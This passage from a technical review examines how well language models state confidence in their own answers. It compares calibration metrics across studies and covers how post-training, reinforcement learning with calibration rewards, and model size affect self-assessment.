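Lower ECE doesn't show that the models became better at recognizing their errors. To measure that, Tian and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence, calculated accuracy among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and took the area under the resulting curve. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on overall accuracy as well as on how well the model ranks its answers, and it equals overall accuracy when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

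By this measure, Llama 2's score with one guess fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, but rose from 0.407 to 0.502 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1's score fell on all three datasets, including a drop from 0.786 to 0.663 on SciQ. Some of the loss may come from lower accuracy, because a single guess is often worse than the most common of 10 sampled answers. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little on TriviaQA and SciQ.

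After temperature scaling, which removes much of the difference in scale between the confidence scores, four guesses gave a worse Brier score than sampled agreement on TriviaQA in all five models. On SciQ, four guesses gave a better score in four models, but never by more than about 0.02. So on these two datasets, stated confidence mostly corrected the scale of the scores and added little information about which answers were right. It did so with one reply instead of 10, which saves money for anyone paying per reply.

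On TruthfulQA, by contrast, stated confidence improved the Brier score in every model, but from a very poor starting point. GPT-4's score went from 0.362 with sampled agreement to 0.245 with stated confidence and four guesses, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50%. Sampled agreement probably does badly on this dataset because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it across samples.

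When Tian and colleagues asked for phrases such as "likely" instead of numbers, GPT-3.5 and especially GPT-4 chose less confident ones on TruthfulQA than on the other datasets, apparently because its questions were harder. But they didn't lower their confidence enough. Converting the phrases to numbers with a survey of people gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.306 on TruthfulQA. ECE fell to 0.125 when the researchers instead assigned each phrase the accuracy of the answers given with it on other questions from the same dataset. This improvement comes from known answers rather than from the model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how models interpret probability words. They mostly put the words in the same order as people do, but the probabilities they assign are less well calibrated.

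### High numbers that carry little information

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were much more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked GPT-3, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 70B chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give an answer and a confidence in one reply, on eight tests that included arithmetic, law and business ethics. The stated confidences were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Average ECE ranged from 0.180 in GPT-4 to 0.520 in GPT-3, and average AUROC from 0.627 to 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

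Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. Reward models that favour high stated confidence may have contributed to it in the preference-trained models. Telling GPT-3.5 to be "confident" or "cautious" made very little difference.

The two studies share three models, and their results differ less than their conclusions. GPT-4's ECE for one guess ranged from 0.024 to 0.350 across Tian and colleagues' three datasets and from 0.085 to 0.310 across Xiong and colleagues' eight. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled agreement, which was often even worse, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with what a useful confidence measure should achieve. Stated confidence can therefore be better than sampled agreement and still be a poor measure.

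The choice of tasks also matters. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 answered only 28% of the problems correctly when it didn't reason first, and its ECE was 0.66. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 80% and ECE fell to 0.10, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

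Sampled agreement did much better on these tasks than in Tian and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-3.5 reasoned first, agreement among five responses had an average AUROC of 0.730 over five tests, against 0.564 for stated confidence. On GSM8K the scores were 0.927 and 0.548. Faulty calculations tend to lead to different wrong numbers, so disagreement is a good indicator of error in arithmetic, but a popular misconception gives the same wrong answer each time. Whether stated confidence beats sampled agreement may therefore depend on the kind of errors a model makes, with stated confidence more likely to do better on factual questions than on mathematics.

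Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-3. When the prompt asked for several guesses, the probability of the answer tokens had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on all five tests, with an average of 0.625 against 0.542. Both averages are low, but in this model the token probabilities contained some information about correctness that stated confidence left out.

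### Why several guesses help

Despite their pessimism, Xiong and colleagues confirmed that asking for several guesses helps. In GPT-3.5, this lowered average ECE over five tests from 0.413 to 0.178. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. On business ethics, accuracy was 67% with either prompt, while ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.124 and AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.733. So considering alternatives can also improve the ranking of answers, although Tian and colleagues saw little sign of this on TriviaQA or SciQ.

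Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, went further and asked for a probability for every possible label at once. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, sort short texts by emotion, and work out which of 60 things a user wanted a voice assistant to do. These are the ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

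| Task | Accuracy | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 93–94% | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 51–55% | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
| Requests, 60 labels | 69–79% | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

In the emotions row, both Claude models were wrong almost half the time, yet their ECEs were below 0.08 even without a correction. A model that stated 90% to 100% whatever the question would have had an ECE of around 0.4. The low ECEs fit the idea that models state more sensible numbers when they have to divide probability among alternatives. But this isn't a clean test, because Wang and colleagues didn't ask the same models for confidence in a single label, and they didn't report AUROC.

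They also point out an easy mistake in rescaling stated probabilities. Temperature scaling starts from logits, and a commercial model's reply contains only probabilities. If one puts the probabilities into the formula as though they were logits, a stated 99% against 1% becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.01}} \approx 0.73$$

before any temperature is applied. The result looks underconfident, so the fitted temperature comes out below 1 even when the model was overconfident. Taking the logarithm of each stated probability first avoids this.

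### Open models before and after post-training

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues asked the same model for its confidence before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, in their tests of six open models on MMLU. These are the ECEs for each base model and for its post-trained version in the normal chat format:

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
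|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.191 → 0.233 | 0.348 → 0.513 | 0.316 → 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.027 → 0.113 | 0.173 → 0.414 | 0.275 → 0.451 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.164 → 0.214 | 0.454 → 0.654 | 0.412 → 0.545 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.133 → 0.194 | 0.404 → 0.676 | 0.359 → 0.567 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.021 → 0.655 | 0.456 → 0.713 | 0.345 → 0.548 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.043 → 0.318 | 0.521 → 0.677 | 0.336 → 0.456 |

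Post-training made all three measures worse in every model. The post-trained models' stated percentages were also worse calibrated than their P(True), by a wide margin in all but Gemma 3 4B, where both were very poorly calibrated. Asking these models for a percentage didn't recover anything that post-training had damaged. The base models were already bad at stating their confidence as a percentage, presumably because ordinary text gives them little practice at doing this for their own answers.

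These errors look far larger than those in Tian and colleagues' study, but much of the difference comes from scoring. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's chosen answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options. Suppose a model chooses the right option 70% of the time and states 90% confidence in any option it is asked about. Its ECE is 0.20 over its chosen answers and 0.65 over all the options. If it stated 90% for its favourite and 3% for each of the others, its ECE over all the options would be only about 0.10. Scoring every option therefore heavily penalizes a model for agreeing with whatever option it is shown, a tendency that scoring only chosen answers can't detect.

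Asking about the options one at a time also removes the benefit of comparing them. In Wang and colleagues' study, models had to divide their probability among all the labels in a single reply. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, models judged each option separately, and the four numbers did not have to add up to 100%.

Asking for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next probably also made the stated percentages look worse than they would in a normal conversation. When GPT-3.5 made a single guess, this layout worked worse than the others. Its stated confidence was then no better than P(True) on SciQ (0.340 against 0.312) and only slightly better on the other two datasets, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

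Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also selected the models' percentages from a fixed list instead of letting the models write them freely. They calculated the probability of every percentage from 0 to 100, adjusted it for how likely that percentage was without the question, and took the percentage with the highest adjusted probability. The adjustment is meant to stop an option's length from affecting the result, but the selected percentage may differ from the one a user would have seen.

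### A newer test of chosen answers

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) helps separate these explanations. Like Tian and colleagues, Proskurina and colleagues scored only the chosen answer, and like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they compared base models with their post-trained versions. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, then asked the model how probable it was that this option was correct.

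Stated confidence at best matched the calibration of answer probability in the post-trained models. So the poor performance of small open models doesn't depend on scoring all four options. But the ECE of stated confidence fell after post-training in six of nine comparisons, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw it rise every time.

The results for Llama 3.1 help to explain this, with the base model before each arrow and the post-trained model after it:

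| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged just under 50% on every test, and the post-trained model's averaged just over 90%. Neither average followed accuracy, and the post-trained model was most confident on MMLU, where its accuracy was lowest. Post-training improved ECE on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA because 90% happened to be closer than 50% to the model's accuracy, and worsened it on MMLU, where 90% was further away. When the researchers score all four options, accuracy is always 25%, so the same rise from 50% to 90% can only make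 calibration look worse.

After post-training, Qwen2.5's average stated confidence on MMLU was 68.7%, close to its accuracy of 71.7%, but its ECE was 0.298 because the individual confidence scores were badly wrong. On CommonsenseQA, its stated confidence averaged only 39%, while it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. So post-trained models don't always overstate their confidence, and simply lowering the scores would have made Qwen2.5's calibration worse.

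Multiple-choice tests may especially favour answer probabilities, because the answer options are given and phrasing matters less. In Tan and colleagues' test on free-form trivia, the final Olmo 2 7B model's answer probabilities and stated confidence were about equally well calibrated, but both were far worse calibrated than the base model's answer probabilities.

Asking for confidence in words didn't recover the lost calibration in the small models Proskurina and colleagues tested. In all nine cases, the post-trained model's stated confidence had a higher ECE than the base model's answer probability. For Llama 3.1 on MMLU, the two ECEs were 0.237 and 0.005.

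Asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to state their confidence recovered some calibration compared with measuring agreement among their sampled answers, at least on factual questions and especially when the models were asked for several guesses. It isn't known how close they came to their base models, because Tian and colleagues tested a base version's probabilities only for Llama 2 70B. It is also unclear whether newer commercial models would show the same advantage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2 didn't compare stated confidence with sampled agreement or ask for several guesses.

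## What does reinforcement learning on checkable answers do to self-assessment?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually makes a model more accurate on the kind of problem it trains on, but often leaves its stated confidence near 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have partly corrected this overconfidence by adding a confidence term to the reward, but they disagree about whether doing so reduces accuracy.

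### A reward with no term for doubt

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly and states a confidence of $q$. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is $p$, whatever the value of $q$. A lucky guess stated with 99% confidence earns as much as an answer the model could have proved. This reward also favors guessing over answering "I don't know", which earns 0, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average.

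The reward does affect answer probabilities. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right otherwise. If the model gives A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

Suppose a model's best guess is right 60% of the time, and the model gives that guess with probability $a$. Accuracy is highest at $a = 1$, whereas the pretraining loss would be lowest at $a = 0.6$. At $a = 1$, the model assigns 100% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time.

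*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that any mixture of correct responses is as good as a single one, although the paper claims that the best policy puts all its probability on one response. The reward therefore doesn't by itself favour one correct solution over another, and the overconfidence comes from questions that the model can't reliably solve.

### Stated confidence before and after training

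In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) started two separate training runs from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other used 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

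Four later studies include similar before-and-after comparisons, all with models trained on mathematics. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, and so did *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used two models from Cohere. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used three models, including a Llama model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model.

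These are the results for stated confidence when the reward depended only on correctness:

| Study and model | ECE, similar tasks | AUROC, similar tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
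| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 | not tested | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
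| Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |

(For the Cohere models, the figures for other tasks are averages over TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions.)

On tasks unlike those in training, ECE rose and AUROC fell in all eight comparisons. On tasks like those in training, ECE mostly fell, but this came from higher accuracy, not better self-assessment. In the run trained on HotpotQA, accuracy on that dataset rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 93% to 100%. On the six other datasets, confidence rose by the same amount, but accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%), so ECE rose.

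Damani and colleagues obtained confidence differently before and after training, which may account for some of the change. The pretrained model usually wrote a number as part of its reply. For the trained model, they appended the start of a sentence about its confidence and let it fill in the number. This is less of a concern for the Cohere results, because every run began from a copy of the model that had already learned the required format for stating confidence.

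Ma and colleagues also measured the probability of the generated text. Its ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, and its AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749. A score that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and they conclude from this that overconfidence got worse. Under their formula, this score cannot exceed the ECE, so they must have averaged over only the answers in those bins. The same score for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Their evidence that overconfidence got worse is therefore weaker than their evidence that discrimination got worse.

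The probabilities still contained information that stated confidence left out. After training, their AUROC was 0.749 in Ma and colleagues' model, against 0.532 for stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.50 for stated confidence. But in their mathematics run, the average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.52, perhaps because a model that has worked through a problem has already settled on its answer before writing it.

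### Reasoning at length and training for correctness

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than models that don't reason at length. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so when they reason more deeply. These findings are compatible, since a model can be better calibrated than another and still be overconfident.

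Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one also mixes two changes, because the reasoning model was trained differently and writes much more before it states its confidence. The extra writing could improve self-assessment even if the training harmed it. For example, a model that gets different answers from two methods has a reason for doubt that it couldn't have found in the question. Reasoning also raises accuracy, which can lower ECE without making confidence more informative, as happened with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

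Separating the two effects requires holding one fixed. Damani and colleagues took the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness and had it analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a numerical confidence. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets. The 0.39 is about the same as the pretrained model's 0.40, so reasoning about uncertainty roughly cancelled the harm that training had done on unfamiliar tasks, but the model was still badly overconfident.

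By contrast, Lee and Lee's Llama model already reasoned at length before the reinforcement learning. On other tasks, its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.53 and its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Its accuracy also fell, from 46.0% to 40.5%, which accounts for more than half of the increase in ECE but can't easily explain why its confidence almost stopped separating right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning before stating confidence probably helps self-assessment, while training only for correctness hurts it, and a reasoning model gets both effects. The size of each effect is less certain for models that write thousands of tokens per answer, because Damani and colleagues' model averaged only about 90 to 250 tokens in these tests.

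### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. At a stated confidence of 0.9, these are 0.99 and −0.81. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

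$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true chance $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance has 0.25. Claiming 100% for the first answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.60.

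The reward needs both terms because, with only the squared error, a model could give an absurd answer to every question, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

The correctness term must also outweigh the penalty for uncertainty, which is why the proof needs a bounded scoring rule. Let $S(q, z)$ be any proper scoring rule for which lower is better, and let the reward be $\lambda z - S(q, z)$. If $W(p)$ is the expected reward for an honest report, its slope is

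$$W'(p) = \lambda - \left[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\right]$$

Wherever the bracket exceeds $\lambda$, an answer that is more likely to be correct earns less reward. For the squared error, the bracket is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is never above 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough to prevent this. For the log loss, the bracket is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite $\lambda$ is enough.

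With the log loss and $\lambda = 1$, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Trying to answer correctly therefore earns more only when the chance of success is above about 65%.

The theorem describes the best behaviour under the reward and doesn't show that training will find it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training got much of the way there:

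| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR also raised AUROC from about 0.5 with the correctness reward to between 0.60 and 0.69, so the model got better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones rather than just lowering its confidence overall. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets, still far better than after training for correctness alone.

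The confidence was still of limited use on unfamiliar tasks, where the mathematics model had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's solutions matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). But the classifier is a second large model, and its ECE on other tasks was 0.33 (0.27 with a squared-error loss), so RLCR's advantage was clearest outside the training domain.

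### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR was about as accurate as training for correctness alone, but Ma and colleagues did not. In their tests of Qwen3 8B on five sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 60.4% after correctness-only training and 56.5% after RLCR. (When they asked the correctness-only model to state its confidence too, its accuracy was 57.4%, so some of the difference may come from the prompt.)

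They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. Suppose a model is overconfident, and the responses it is more confident in are right more often. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower average confidence, so it makes them less common. If $R$ is the correctness of a response, $\phi$ its confidence, $c$ the average confidence and $\ell$ the calibration loss, Ma and colleagues derive this inner product between the two gradients:

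$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

For an overconfident model, both factors after the minus sign are positive, so the gradients point in partly opposite directions.

But the proof treats accuracy, the target for the model's confidence, as fixed, even though training changes it. Suppose a model's confidence averages 95% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones. If training raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points, its average confidence rises by only 1 point, so its overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) shrinks by 9 points. Even where the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, a step that combines them can still improve both unless the conflict is severe.

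RLCR might also reduce accuracy in a simpler way. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. On hard problems, where a well-calibrated model reports low confidence, the reward therefore does little to train it toward right answers. Standard training rescales the rewards for each question, which offsets some of this effect. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR barely lowered accuracy on the fairly easy MATH-500 problems (from 90.4% to 90.2%) but lowered it by nearly 10 points on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition (from 42.5% to 32.8%). These results fit the explanation, though the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems.

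Ma and colleagues' own method is decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last, and each part has its own reward. The reward for the first part is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for the second part is

$$-\left|\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{z} + z\right)\right|$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. If six of the eight are right, the target confidence is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group of eight responses, then uses it to adjust only the tokens in its own part of the response. A poor confidence estimate therefore can't directly discourage the reasoning that came before it.

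Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, since the outcome of a single response is always 0 or 1. Absolute error is an odd choice, though, because the paper's theorem about optimal confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one. If six of a model's eight answers are right and it can't tell which, it should report 0.75. Under this reward, its best report is 0.875, because three quarters of the responses have that target.

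DCPO still outperformed RLCR, with an accuracy of 60.8% versus 56.5% and an ECE of 0.128 versus 0.139. Without the separation between the two parts, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. These results are better evidence for separating the rewards than the argument about gradients is.

Other groups found smaller accuracy losses from RLCR. The five studies compare RLCR with correctness-only training 11 times, on tasks like those the models were trained on. RLCR was less accurate in ten of these comparisons, but by only about 2 points or less in six. The four larger losses were 3.5 to 4.5 points in each of Ma and colleagues' three models and 7.4 points in Lee and Lee's Llama model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR was slightly more accurate (65.3%) than both correctness-only training (64.2%) and DCPO (64.7%).

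A large trade-off therefore isn't inevitable, but it isn't clear what causes one. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both trained Qwen3 8B on the same collection of mathematics problems but got different results, so details of the training or testing must matter.

### Confidence that sticks to a few values

Even when rewarded for calibration, models tend to state the same few confidence values. Wang and colleagues argue that this problem begins before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high for wrong answers too.

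RLCR didn't spread out Qwen3 8B's confidence scores much. After training, the model was 39 percentage points less accurate on the MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning explores. It can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it and $J$ the average reward over all the values, the gradient for that value's logit is

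$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as 0.95 in 98% of its responses and as 0.6 in the other 2%. The gradient towards 0.6 is about 0.0024. If the model gave each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.031, or 13 times as large. With eight responses per question, there is an 85% chance that none of them contains 0.6.

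This explains slow progress better than it explains complete failure, since the gradient grows as the better number becomes more common. RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82 in Wang and colleagues' final tests.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each training question and gives each response a new confidence, halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average confidence still equals the success rate, 0.6, so the training doesn't encourage the model to overstate or understate its chances on that question.

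Many questions had only right or only wrong responses, so 61% of these targets were 0 or 1. The training data therefore includes equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence numbers from all of these responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it isn't trained to make mistakes.

CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods that the researchers tried, including RLCR and DCPO:

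| Method, without → with CalibSFT | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |

Accuracy didn't fall in either case. The supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on other tasks from 0.657 to 0.612. Combining CalibSFT with RLCR works better, but the confidence estimates on other tasks are still weak. Their Brier score was 0.232, only a little better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%.

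Finlay and colleagues do describe a collapse during training, in the confidence that the model states before it starts to reason. They ask the model for one number before the reasoning and another after the answer. The first, like P(IK), is meant to predict the model's success rate on the question. The second, like P(True), is meant to predict whether that particular answer is correct. The first number has the same target in every response to a question, so if the model writes nearly the same number each time, the rewards hardly differ, and an algorithm that compares those responses has little to learn from. Training on only the first number for 100 to 400 steps, before adding the other rewards, prevented the collapse.

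The same study shows how a low ECE can hide the problem. A 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, among the best in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. Its stated confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, propose to stop sampling the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads the confidence from their relative probability, much as with P(True). If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the two logits and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the confidence is

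$$c = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

This confidence score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on which numbers the model tends to write. It is also a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can reduce the squared error directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. Removing the sampling also removes noise. A model that writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time for the same answer has a Brier score 0.04 worse than one that always reports the average, 0.7.

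The drawback is that the model's reply no longer includes its confidence, so users see the number only if the developer displays it.

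## After post-training, do larger and newer models judge themselves better?

Larger post-trained models usually have lower calibration error than smaller ones from the same family, but mostly because they answer more questions correctly. Their confidence changes much less with size than their accuracy does. Some newer commercial models seem better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, although the evidence comes from only a few tests.

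### Calibration loss by model size

For the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, subtracting each base model's ECE from that of its post-trained version in the chat format shows how much calibration the model lost:

| Model | Answer probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.165 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.240 | 0.177 |
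| Qwen3, 4B | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.200 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.272 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.360 | 0.634 | 0.257 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.143 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.120 |

By answer probability, the larger model lost about half as much calibration as the smaller one in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and 40% as much in Gemma 3. By the other three measures, the larger Llama and Qwen models lost more than the smaller ones, while the larger Gemma model still lost less.

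Differences in accuracy explain much of this disagreement. For answer probabilities after post-training, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 97% for both Qwen models and between 99% and 100% for both Gemma models. The larger Qwen model was 10 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one, and its ECE was 0.10 lower. In Gemma, accuracy was 16 points higher and ECE was 0.18 lower. Since the larger models were about as confident as the smaller ones, their ECE was lower mainly because they made fewer errors.

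Llama 3.1 is a partial exception. Its average confidence rose from about 86% at the smaller size to 90% at the larger one, but its probabilities also became slightly more informative. A model that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.213 at the smaller size and 0.164 at the larger one. The Llama models scored 0.201 and 0.143, so both beat this baseline, the larger one by slightly more. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

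Higher accuracy couldn't lower ECE on the other three measures, because they cover all four options of every question. After post-training, stated percentages were better calibrated in the larger Llama and Gemma models than in the smaller ones, but worse in the larger Qwen model (an ECE of 0.676, against 0.654 for the smaller one). The larger Qwen model's ECE means that it stated an average confidence of about 93% in the options it was shown.

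The larger models look somewhat better when measured by P(True). After post-training, all three had lower ECEs and Brier scores than their smaller relatives, although two of them had lost more calibration. But only Llama 3.1 70B had a better Brier score (0.183) than a model that always reported 25% would have (0.188).

### Small models that state about the same confidence at every size

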